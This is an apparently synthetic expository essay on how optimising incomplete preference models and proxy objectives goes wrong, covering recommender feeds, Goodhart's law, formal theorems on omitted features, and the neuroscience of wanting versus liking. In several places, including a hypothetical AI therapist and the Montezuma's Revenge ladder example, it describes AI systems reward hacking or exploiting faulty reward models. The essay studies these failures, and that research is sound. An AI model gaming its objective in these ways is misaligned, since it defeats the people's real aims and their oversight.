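# What goes wrong when simplified models of human preferences are optimised

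## What a model of preferences is and what it leaves out

Software that serves people needs some account of what they want. A video service records what each viewer watched, and a company that trains a chatbot collects ratings of its answers. A *preference model* is any representation of what a person wants that a system uses to choose what to do for them. All such models leave something out, usually because it is hard to measure. A system that optimises an incomplete model hard enough can produce results the person would have rejected. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have worked on parts of this problem.

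*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before noticing. The host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may have loved the chips and want more, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl to the other side of the room. If the bowl had held salad, there would be much less doubt that the guest wanted more. A host who assumes that guests want whatever they eat would refill either bowl, and refilling the chips could make the guest's evening worse.

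The host's simple preference model is that people want more of whatever they finish. The quantity eaten is the *proxy objective*, the measurable quantity that a system maximises in place of what is valued. *Optimisation* is the search for the action that scores highest on it. The host can only choose whether to refill, so there is little to search. Kleinberg and his co-authors ask the reader to imagine a host who could engineer chips precisely enough to maximise how many the guest eats. They concede that this stretches the metaphor, but a platform that picks each post from a vast amount of content is in roughly that position.

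AI developers also rely on preference models. A research brief from IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, lists several methods in which people or other models rank and compare answers, or give feedback that guides a model as it learns by trial and error. The institute warns that people's actions may not reflect what they want.

It is still reasonable to infer what people want from their behaviour, because behavioural data is plentiful and doesn't depend on people answering surveys honestly. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that if people never acted on impulse, longer sessions on a platform would mean happier users. Their formal model examines what happens when people do act on impulse.

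### Kinds of preference

A man lies in bed at one in the morning, scrolling through short videos on his phone. He enjoys perhaps one in ten. He has work at eight and wishes he would stop, but he keeps watching.

His *behavioural preferences*, which economists call revealed preferences, are the wants an observer would infer from what he does. He watched two hours of video, so the observer would infer that he wanted to. His *stated preferences* are what he reports when asked. If a survey pops up in the app, he may tap "more like this" to get rid of it, or he may say he wants less of the app altogether. People answering such questions can lie, forget to mention something, or not know the answer. His *reflective preferences* are what he wants after thinking it over, in his case to be asleep by midnight.

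*Idealised preferences* are the wants a person would have under improved conditions, which puts them a step further from the evidence. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models ... Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, contrast revealed preferences with "considered" ones, the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. For the man in bed, that might mean knowing how tomorrow afternoon will feel, having a friend awake to talk to, and being able to put the phone down at will. Nobody has observed him in that state, so a designer has to estimate his idealised preferences, and the designer's own idea of a good life can get into the estimate. Still, some wants hardly show up in behaviour. Lazar and colleagues describe a user who would endorse a public sphere that supports democratic debate but never meets a button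 that would let them express that.

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced the standard terms for describing reflective preferences. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, while a second-order desire is a desire to have, or to act on, some other desire. People can form second-order desires because, as Frankfurt (2005) described it, they can step back from what they notice themselves feeling and approve or disapprove of it. His best-known example is the unwilling addict, who takes the drug because of a craving he wants to be without. His will is therefore, in the words of Pomona College notes on the 1971 paper, "not the will that he wants to have".

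These kinds of evidence also pick up different states inside the person. *Wanting* is being moved to get something, *liking* is enjoying it, and *approving* is judging it good to have or do. The man in bed wants the next video, but he likes few of the videos and approves of none. *Liking, Wanting and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (Berridge and Robinson, 2016) reports that wanting and liking depend on separable brain circuits, though ordinary speech doesn't distinguish them. *Acknowledging human preference types to support value learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of each of the eight combinations of the three states being present or absent. People like and approve of many hobbies that they can rarely bring themselves to start. Some addicts want a drug they no longer enjoy and don't approve of taking.

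The post also proposes a measurement for each state: facial expressions, body language or questionnaires for liking, behaviour for wanting, and stated preferences for approving. These measurements don't match the states exactly. "Did you enjoy the last hour?" is about liking and "Was it a good use of your time?" is about approving, but both produce stated preferences, and the man in bed could truthfully answer "a bit" to the first and "no" to the second. The post's warning about relying on behaviour alone is sound. A program that learns a dieter's goals only from what the dieter eats may conclude that the goal is to eat as much sugar as possible.

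Telling the three apart does not settle which of them a system should serve. Kleinberg and his co-authors say they adopt the perspective that the preferences of the patient, long-run part of a person are the real ones. A critic could ask why the part that makes plans should always outrank the part that enjoys immediate pleasures, such as eating chips.

### Compulsive consumption

*Compulsive consumption* is continued use that the person does not endorse and finds hard to stop. Someone who watches two hours of video after a late shift, enjoys them, and on reflection thinks them well spent is a heavy user but not a compulsive one. The service's log may still look just like that of someone who watched for two hours while wishing he were asleep. Someone who disapproves of the habit and drops it without effort the next evening isn't a compulsive user either.

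The definition does not require a clinical addiction, and many people who regret how they spent their evenings would not meet the diagnostic criteria for one. *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished philosophy paper, gives a mild example. Its author plays solitaire as a break from writing, decides to stop after this round, and then finds himself playing another, even though he is bored, expects no pleasure from winning and is not at all reluctant to get back to work. He calls this a minor nuisance, whereas an addict's urge can take over a whole life, and he leaves open what explains the difference.

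Researchers also disagree about what addiction is. In *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, Holton and Berridge (2014) describe a debate polarised between those two views. One camp sees addiction as something close to a disease, in which the addict can do nothing to resist the urge. William James quoted a drinker who said he could not keep from crossing a room to a keg of rum, even under continuous cannon fire. In *The Addict in Us all*, Dill and Holton (2014) argue that the psychology of addiction resembles ordinary temptation in important respects. If they are right, the man with the phone and the addict differ less in kind than the clinical label suggests. The definition of compulsive consumption works on either view, because it depends only on whether the person endorses the use and how hard it is to stop.

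One weakness is that it relies on the person's own endorsement, and a service that someone uses every day for years may have influenced what that person endorses.

### Goodhart's law and three ways to simplify

The trouble with proxies is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set monetary targets. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relation to national income, and through it to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures chosen as targets. Goodhart remarked on this at a conference in Sydney that July. According to his law, a regularity seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The wording most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it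 ceases to be a good measure", was written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

Goodhart's law began as a humorous aside based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, according to a first-person account that reads as Goodhart's own and is reprinted in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018). He told an interviewer, in Radix UK's *Big data*, that he is better known for this throwaway line than for perhaps hundreds of serious articles. The Central Bank Online account also explains how the law works. People under a target change their behaviour to meet it, and the authorities who set the target may change their own behaviour too, or ignore manipulation they notice, so that they can claim success. In the party example, the host takes a measure that works for salad and extends it to chips, and the guest isn't gaming the host. The law as people now use it therefore covers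 at least two different processes.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how trained AI models exploit their scoring, gives a condition that covers both. If $r^*(x,y)$ is the true value of an output $y$ in a situation $x$, and $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ is its proxy score, the proxy is misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order that $r^*$ puts on the outputs. A system that picks the top-scoring option uses only the order of the scores, so a proxy can have every number wrong and do no harm as long as the best option still scores highest.

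An example with invented numbers shows how the order can fail. Suppose the video service can give the man in bed either a feed that ends or one that doesn't. Suppose also that his *true utility*, meaning how good the outcome is by his own full standard, is his enjoyment minus twice the hours of sleep he loses.

| | Enjoyment | Hours of sleep lost | Minutes watched | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
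| Feed that ends | 3 | 0 | 20 | 3 |
| Endless feed | 4 | 2 | 140 | 0 |

A proxy can *omit a feature*. If the service counts enjoyment but ignores sleep, the endless feed scores higher, 4 to 3. The same proxy would work well for choosing among feeds that don't reduce sleep, which is one reason such omissions go unnoticed in testing.

A model can *weight the features wrongly*. Suppose the service deducts a quarter of a point per hour of lost sleep, where the man would deduct two points. The endless feed still scores higher, 3.5 to 3. If the service deducts one point per hour, the weight is still only half the man's, but the feed that ends scores higher, 3 to 2, as it should.

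A model can also *track something merely correlated* with what matters. Minutes watched often go together with enjoyment, but here they favour the endless feed by 140 to 20. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a formula for a milder version, in which a learned score is only partly based on true quality: $r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is how acceptable an answer truly is, $s$ is some feature that raters happened to reward, such as a confident tone, and $\alpha$ is the share of the score that comes from $q$. Even with $\alpha = 0.8$, a worse answer can win if its tone is more confident. An answer with $q = 0.9$ and $s = 0.1$ scores 0.74, while one with $q = 0.7$ and $s = 1$ scores 0.76. The paper's appendix works through a case in which training against such a score lowers the rate of acceptable answers, even though the score looked predictive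 in the training data.

Real proxies don't always fit just one of these headings. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) built nine faulty proxies for simulated tasks and sorted them into wrong weights, wrong concepts and too narrow a scope. Its example of narrow scope is a city that monitors traffic only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. It classes a pandemic policy that ignores political cost as a wrong concept, but both proxies are also omissions, because each leaves out a feature. Four of the nine proxies did not lead to a drop in the true objective, so a simplification does not always cause *proxy failure*, in which maximising the proxy eventually lowers true utility.

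### Three causes of a bad outcome

Suppose the service switches to the endless feed, and the man's sessions grow from 20 minutes to 140. He sleeps badly and says he regrets it. The feed may not be the cause, since people with insomnia also reach for their phones, and Lazar and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether recommender systems cause the wider problems of online life. But if the feed is responsible, it could have caused the trouble in three different ways.

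The operator may have other goals. It sells advertising and can show more of it in longer sessions, and its engineers may know that the user would rather be asleep. In that case, its model of his preferences could be excellent. Evidence for this would come from inside the company: what staff knew, which tests they ran, and what managers did with the results.

The model of the user may be wrong. Here the operator sincerely wants him to be well off and takes his 140 minutes as a sign that he is. Kleinberg and colleagues isolate this cause by assuming a platform that aims only at its users' welfare, and they find that it can still make poor choices. They think the exercise is useful even to readers who mostly blame profit, because firms pursue profit through their users' psychology, and regulators need to understand that psychology to know which practices to restrict. A gap between the operator's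 measure and the users' own judgement of their time would support this diagnosis, provided the operator had no reason to prefer its measure. That condition is hard to meet in practice because a firm that earns money from a mistaken model has little incentive to correct it, so the two causes often occur together.

Finally, the system may have changed the user. A *preference shift* is a change in what a person wants that the system serving them has caused. Perhaps the man read novels in bed a year ago, and short videos have since left him with no patience for novels. To show that the service caused such a change, researchers would have to measure people's wants before and after they use it and compare them with similar people who did not, which a single survey can't do, however careful. If the shift goes far enough, the man may stop regretting his evenings, and then he will choose the endless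 feed, say he wants it and endorse it on reflection. An accurate model of his present wants will rank the feed highly too, and someone will have to decide whether the wants he had a year ago still count.

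## Theory of incomplete objectives

The endless feed scored higher than the feed that ends because the service's score left out sleep. That example involved one choice between two options, but many systems can keep making small adjustments. The questions are then how much they reduce whatever the objective leaves out, and whether that loss exceeds the gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalised these questions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

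In the model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each feature a person cares about. More of any feature is better, so true utility $U(s)$ rises strictly in each. Each feature has a lower bound $b_i$; for example, hours of sleep can't go below zero. A state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost function $C$ also rises strictly in every feature. This constraint represents limited time, money or attention. The proxy depends on only $J < L$ of the features. A machine starts from the state $s^{(0)}$ and moves through feasible states, by any route, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

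The paper's example is a content recommender with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, because revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose that revenue and quality start at 3, diversity and well-being start at 6, and no feature can fall below zero. True utility starts at 18. Maximising the proxy raises revenue and quality to about 7.07 each and reduces the other two to zero, which lowers true utility to 14.1. The highest possible true utility is 20, with all four features at 5. In the paper's own simulation, true utility rises, levels off and then falls, and optimisation ends in a loss whichever two features the designers choose.

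Their first theorem explains why diversity and well-being end at zero. Suppose the machine has settled in a state where some omitted feature is still above its minimum. Lowering that feature slightly frees resources and leaves the proxy unchanged, because the feature isn't in it. The machine can then use those resources to increase a feature that is in the proxy, which raises the proxy, so the original state was not the maximum. Therefore, if the machine settles in any state, every omitted feature is at its minimum there.

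The proof does not depend on how much people value the omitted feature, but it requires the features to compete for the same resources. If diverse content brought in advertising revenue, cutting diversity would free no resources and the argument would fail. The proof also requires the machine to have full control over the features. A feed lacks that control, since the man in bed will eventually fall asleep whatever it shows him.

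### When running down a feature does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving a feature to its minimum isn't always a mistake, and their second theorem gives a condition under which it is. Take all the states that satisfy $C(s) \le 0$ and have true utility of at least $u$, ignoring the lower bounds. The theorem is that this set is *compact* (here, bounded and including its own edge) for every $u$ if and only if every incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. This means that for any level $u$, however low, and any omitted feature $k$, there is a threshold $B$ such that, if $b_k$ is below $B$, maximising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to $u$ or less.

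The proof that compactness leads to harm reuses the trade from the first theorem. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score among the feasible states with utility of at least $u$. If the omitted feature can still be reduced in that state, the machine can reduce it slightly, increase a feature in the proxy, and get a higher score. The feasible states with the highest proxy scores must therefore have utility below $u$.

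Loosely, the condition holds when changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are the usual reason. A feature's *sensitivity* is defined as $\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}\right)^{-1}$, the utility that a little more of the feature adds per unit of resources it uses. If sensitivity falls towards zero as a feature grows, compactness follows under some technical assumptions.

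In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth (2026) accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. His example has two non-negative features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True utility is $x + y$ and the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, so each further unit of either feature doubles that feature's term in the constraint. The best feasible state is $x = y \approx 3.32$, with a true utility of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is $x$ alone. Maximising the proxy drives $y$ to zero and raises $x$ until $2^x = 19$, which gives a state near (4.25, 0).

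The table follows a machine that starts at (3, 3) and uses up any spare resources before it takes anything from beauty.

| State $(x, y)$ | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 6 |
| (4.17, 1) | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 of a unit of happiness, but the machine still does it. Over the whole path, true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. A machine that starts at (2, 2) can first increase happiness without giving up any beauty. It can go straight to (4, 2), where true utility is 6, and then it follows the same path down to 4.25. That is slightly better than the 4 it started with, but much worse than if it had stopped at (4, 2).

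Compactness holds for both starting points, so it can't explain why true utility falls from one and rises from the other. It rises from (2, 2) only because beauty can't fall below zero. If the lower bound were −10, the final state would be about (4.32, −10), with a true utility of −5.68, and true utility would fall sharply from both starting points. Neth's first criticism is that the theorem guarantees that some lower bound is low enough for harm, but the actual bound may not be that low.

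Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function that is bounded below. With such a function, every state has utility of at least $u$ if $u$ is low enough. The set in the theorem then includes every state that satisfies the cost constraint, so it extends downwards without limit and is not compact. Neth's example replaces $x + y$ with $\sigma(x+y) = 1/(1+e^{-(x+y)})$, which maps all utilities into the range from 0 to 1 and keeps their order. The proxy still leads to the same corner, and the corner is still worse than (3, 3), but compactness now fails. Neth concludes that a proxy can fail without doing unlimited harm, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell were asking when harm is unlimited, which a utility function that is bounded below rules out by definition.

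He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state with the highest possible true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy puts all the omitted features at their minimum, so under Minimal Balance it can't reach the best state. The condition sometimes fails, for example when true utility is $x + 2y$, the proxy is $y$, and the constraint is $2^{x+3} + 2^y \le 20$. Raising $x$ uses up so much of the limit of 20 that the best state has $x = 0$, and maximising the proxy reaches that state.

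*Actual Balance* holds at a starting state if some omitted feature is above its minimum there, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy then ends in a state worse than the start. In the example, no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, and fails at (2, 2), which is worth 4. Minimal Balance holds in both cases.

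Both conditions also require less of the utility function than compactness does. Actual Balance depends only on how utility ranks the states, and Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. Rescaling utility can destroy compactness even when it preserves the ranking, as the squeezed version of $x + y$ shows.

Actual Balance seems to me to come close to assuming its conclusion. The first theorem establishes that omitted features go to their minimum, and Actual Balance adds only that this would be worse than the status quo. The condition is still useful, because people can often judge whether it holds. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Someone who knows the field can tell whether many insignificant papers would be worse than what the department publishes now, even if nobody can write down a formula for good research.

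Neth measures the loss in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap in true utility between the best feasible state and the one the proxy leads to, which is 2.40 in the example. Measuring beauty and optimising for true utility is worthwhile if doing so uses up less utility than that. *Actual proxy loss* is how much worse the proxy's end state is than the starting point. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2).

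All of these results concern where optimisation ends, and none shows how quickly it gets there. Gao and colleagues measured curves like the one in the table in trained reward models, but the theorems don't predict where such a curve will turn. Errors in a proxy can also affect training before it reaches its end point. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy gradient training, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn high scores. If a bad output scores above the model's starting average but below the best output, the model will not end up favouring it. Training can still stall near that output, which slows the rise in true reward.

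### Features that are almost left out

Designers often give a feature some weight, only far too little. A simple model with logarithms shows what that costs. An assistant plans how a woman divides her free hours among friends, music and exercise. Let $f_i$ be the share of her hours that goes to activity $i$, and let $w_i$ be how much the activity matters to her, with the weights adding up to one. Suppose her true utility is

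$$U(f) = \sum_i w_i \ln f_i.$$

The logarithm builds in diminishing returns. At the best division of her time, moving a minute from one activity to another makes no difference, so $w_i / f_i$ must be the same for all of them. That happens when each share equals its weight, $f_i = w_i$. An assistant that works from mistaken weights $v_i$ will choose $f_i = v_i$ instead, and she loses

$$\sum_i w_i \ln w_i - \sum_i w_i \ln v_i = \sum_i w_i \ln \frac{w_i}{v_i}.$$

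This is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the true weights from the assumed ones, a standard statistical measure of how poorly one set of proportions approximates another.

Suppose the three activities matter equally to her, so each true weight is one third. The last column below gives the cut in her free time that would be as bad as the loss if she divided the remaining hours perfectly.

| Assumed weights | Loss | Equivalent cut in free time |
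|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.91 | 60% |
| 0.50, 0.499, 0.001 | 1.67 | 81% |

An assistant that gets all the weights moderately wrong does almost no harm, but one that gives exercise almost no weight does as much harm as taking away 60% of her free time, even though it still plans a little exercise. Each further tenfold reduction in that weight adds about 0.77 to the loss, which grows without limit as the weight approaches zero.

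The loss grows without limit because the logarithm makes zero exercise infinitely bad. In reality, never exercising makes someone only finitely worse off, and a utility function with a floor would cap the loss. The difference between the first two rows doesn't depend on this infinite penalty. It suggests that a designer with limited time should look for features that are missing or nearly missing before refining the weights of the others.

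### Means mistaken for ends

A proxy can also go wrong when it includes every state of the world and scores most of them correctly. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. If health is the reason, a helpful assistant would look for healthier ice cream, while one that assumes she enjoys vegetables will cook them more often.

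The paper separates the *reward* of a state, which is how good it is to be there, from its *value*, which also counts the rewards the state is likely to lead to. A proxy $\hat r$ confuses the two to degree $\beta$ if, apart from shifts and changes of scale,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta V_*,$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $V_*$ is the value under the best possible behaviour. One might expect a small $\beta$ to be harmless or even useful, since it rewards a machine for making progress. The authors built an example in which it is disastrous.

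The example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, and a machine that tries to leave it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1, and the machine can either stay there or move on to the terminal goal. The terminal goal has a large reward $M$, and from it the machine returns to the common state. The best policy is always to move, and the worst is to reach the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 at every step.

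When $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a full round lasts 102 steps on average, nearly all of them spent waiting in the common state, and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. The instrumental goal has a high value because the reward of 20 comes right after it. With $\beta = 0.05$, a machine that maximises the proxy still behaves perfectly. With $\beta = 0.07$, staying at the instrumental goal earns a proxy reward of about 0.37 per step, on a scale where the common state gets 0, while a full round earns 0.20 per step. The machine therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever and gets the worst true reward possible. The behaviour changes at a $\beta$ of about 0.06, so a designer who tested the machine just below that point would see nothing wrong.

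Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this three-state example. If the degree of confusion stays above some fixed level, however small, the worst outcome follows once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. They name two properties that make an environment vulnerable. The most rewarding states must be hard to revisit, and some easily revisited state must be likely to lead to high reward later while giving a reward well below average itself.

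They also explain how the confusion can enter a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts human ratings and is used to train another model. A common training method shows people two short stretches of behaviour and asks which is better. The method assumes that people count only the rewards within each stretch, but people also consider how good the situation is at the end of it. In their analysis, the data is unlimited and each comparison is between two single steps from the same state. If people choose in this forward-looking way, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete confusion ($\beta = 1$).

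In 2018 work by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward in *Montezuma's Revenge* had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues imagine a similar failure in an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. An AI trained on choices between transcripts of these sessions might learn to reward the one-minute success. Because a cured patient stops coming, the AI could then score highest by repeating the first exercise forever.

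The therapist is hypothetical, and the paper notes that a well-intentioned provider would spot this behaviour and fix it, and that its definition of confusion is probably too strict for real reward models. Some ways of rewarding progress are also safe in theory. The paper cites earlier work showing that a proxy which scores each action against the best available one leaves the best policies unchanged, though machines trained on an approximate version did poorly in experiments. I take the result as a reason to doubt that a small error in a reward model will have small effects, but it doesn't show how often real errors have large ones.

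### The variants of Goodhart's law

The proxies discussed so far are wrong in a fixed, systematic way, but proxies can also be wrong by chance or because someone games them. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law into four variants. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of artificial agents, illustrates one variant with a basketball team that picks its players by height.

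*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because height and basketball skill are imperfectly correlated. The tallest candidate is probably a good player, but less exceptional in skill than in height. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. Height helps among ordinary candidates, but the tallest person in the world may have a medical condition that makes running difficult. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes *causal* Goodhart as a case in which the proxy and the goal are related, but changing one may not change the other. Thicker soles would make the whole team taller without improving its play. *Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when someone games the measure, such as a candidate who stuffs his shoes before the trial.

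According to *Embedded Agency*, regressional Goodhart looks the easiest to beat, because a selector who knows how noisy the measure is can use Bayes' rule to discount extreme scores. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply, often with little or no warning.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model involves neither chance nor cheating, but it does explain how a correlation can vanish, as Neth points out. Happiness and beauty may tend to occur together in the world as it is, but an optimiser that increases happiness by reducing beauty will break that correlation.

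Even when a measure's errors are purely random, optimising it can do anything from no damage to a great deal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the error. They distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a *strong* one, where it does harm. Which one applies depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. People's heights have a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as average, while incomes have a heavy tail.

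Their analysis assumed that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, then selecting for ever higher scores keeps improving the goal. For options that score above a high threshold $m$, the expected goal is about

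$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the variances of the goal and the error and $c$ is their covariance. With $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, the goal rises by two units for every three units of the measure. Among the top options the correlation between the two fades to nothing, so a statistician who checked it there might conclude that the measure had failed. The authors call this case *benign*.

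They also give a case in which the goal has a light tail, the error has a heavy one, and large errors tend to come with low values of the goal. An extremely high score is then almost always due to a large error. As the threshold rises, the expected goal falls towards zero, its lowest possible value in their example. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* also finds that the damage depends on how the irrelevant part of a score varies with true quality.

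To tell which case applies, a designer would need to know how heavy-tailed the error is and how it relates to the goal. In practice, nobody observes either directly. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest studying which real tasks have heavy-tailed errors.

### Remedies and the information they need

One remedy is to stop the machine from changing any feature the proxy leaves out. In Neth's example, a machine that starts with happiness and beauty both at 3, and must keep beauty there, can raise happiness to at most 3.58. True utility is then 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under this restriction, a suitable proxy rises only when true utility does. The designer doesn't need to measure the omitted features exactly, but does need a way to keep them fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard to require, because the set of omitted features is presumably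 large and unknown.

Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At (4, 2), a little more beauty adds four times as much utility per unit of resources as a little more happiness, so the proxy should switch to beauty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the currently most sensitive features guarantees improvement, at least for small changes, if the machine doesn't waste resources and works slowly enough for people to react. If it might waste them, the best guaranteed result is no gain, achieved by switching it off at once. They also combine both remedies. If the proxy always consists of the most and least sensitive features, and the machine holds the rest constant, the process converges on the best feasible state.

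Neth replies that people use a proxy because they lack the knowledge this requires. To find the most sensitive features, they would have to measure how true utility responds to each feature in every state along the way.

Using several proxies at once is a less demanding approach. A machine that must do well on all of them can less easily exploit the quirks of any one, and Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining measures could reduce random error. However, the proxies must have different errors and together cover everything important. If beauty matters but nobody can measure it, a machine optimising ten different measures of happiness can still sacrifice beauty.

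Neth prefers what he calls chill optimisation. People build the best proxy they can, let the machine work, stop it when things start to get worse, and then try to build a better proxy. Starting from (3, 3), they would stop the machine just after 6.58. They need to be able to tell reliably whether things are improving, but they don't need to measure how good things are. They also need a machine that allows them to switch it off. I think this is the most practical of the remedies, because people often notice decline in things they can't quantify.

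Even so, it can be hard to tell whether the machine is making things better or worse. The harm may be delayed, or something else may be making things worse. The operator may also be watching a number that goes up while users become less happy, as session length can in Kleinberg and his co-authors' model.

A designer could also limit in advance how much the machine can do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study objectives that score outcomes rather than actions. They give conditions under which almost any fixed objective of this kind leads a sufficiently capable machine to catastrophe. They define catastrophe as doing worse than a threshold set no higher than what an untrained machine would achieve. Capability matters because an untrained robot, for example, would only fall over and lie there, while a competent one could rearrange the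 world to raise its score on a faulty objective.

To make such an objective safe, the designer would have to supply an impractically large number of bits of information about what people want. This applies to objectives learned from human choices as well as those written by hand. The paper also shows that limiting the machine's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. In Neth's example, the right limit for a machine starting at (3, 3) would let it raise happiness to 3.58 and no higher. Setting that limit would require knowing roughly where true utility peaks.

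## Models of people who consume more than they want

Theorems about incomplete objectives start from a person's true utility and show how a machine affects it. They don't explain how someone can freely keep choosing something that lowers his own utility, such as scrolling in bed at one in the morning. Neuroscientists have separated wanting from liking in the laboratory, and economists have built models in which a person's choices work against his interests. Other economists think that even a heavy user may be following a sensible plan.

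### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s, the dominant theory of reward was that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Kent Berridge tested the theory in rats, using taste. He needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on how much they chose to eat. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that a rat has to be motivated to approach food before it eats, so a change in motivation can change how much it eats even if the taste stays just as pleasant. Berridge used the rats' facial reactions instead. Sweet tastes make human infants lick their lips and bitter ones make them gape, and rats react in much the same way. An experimenter can put a solution straight into a rat's mouth and watch its face, so the measure doesn't depend on whether the rat would have sought the solution out.

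Experiments on rats suggest that dopamine doesn't cause the pleasure of sweet tastes. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recount that drugs which block dopamine left rats' reactions to sweetness unchanged. Researchers then used a neurotoxin to destroy 98–99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, yet they still licked their lips normally when a sweet solution reached their mouths. Their reactions could also still change. They gaped at a sweet taste after being trained to dislike it, and they licked their lips more when given a drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine.

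In the opposite experiment, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food but did not make them show more pleasure at its taste. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine produces wanting and isn't needed for liking. According to their theory of addiction, repeated and intermittent use of a drug makes vulnerable people's dopamine systems overreact to the drug and to anything associated with it, and this sensitivity can last for years after they stop. The wanting comes in bursts, often when the person encounters a reminder of the drug, and it can grow while the pleasure stays the same or declines.

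Studies of people also suggest that seeking a reward is separate from enjoying it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give sugar and milkshakes the same pleasantness ratings as other people do, even when they are too apathetic to seek out rewards. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. An observer who inferred their preferences from the button presses would have identified a real tendency to choose cocaine, though the users neither noticed this tendency nor enjoyed the drug.

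These findings apply only partly to phone use. Cocaine acts on the dopamine system chemically, while a video acts through the eyes and ears, and Robinson and Berridge say only that sensitisation may play a role in behavioural addictions. Most people exposed to addictive drugs also don't become addicted. According to the review, 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and under 4% of patients prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. The experiments establish that wanting and liking can diverge, but they don't show how often a feed causes this.

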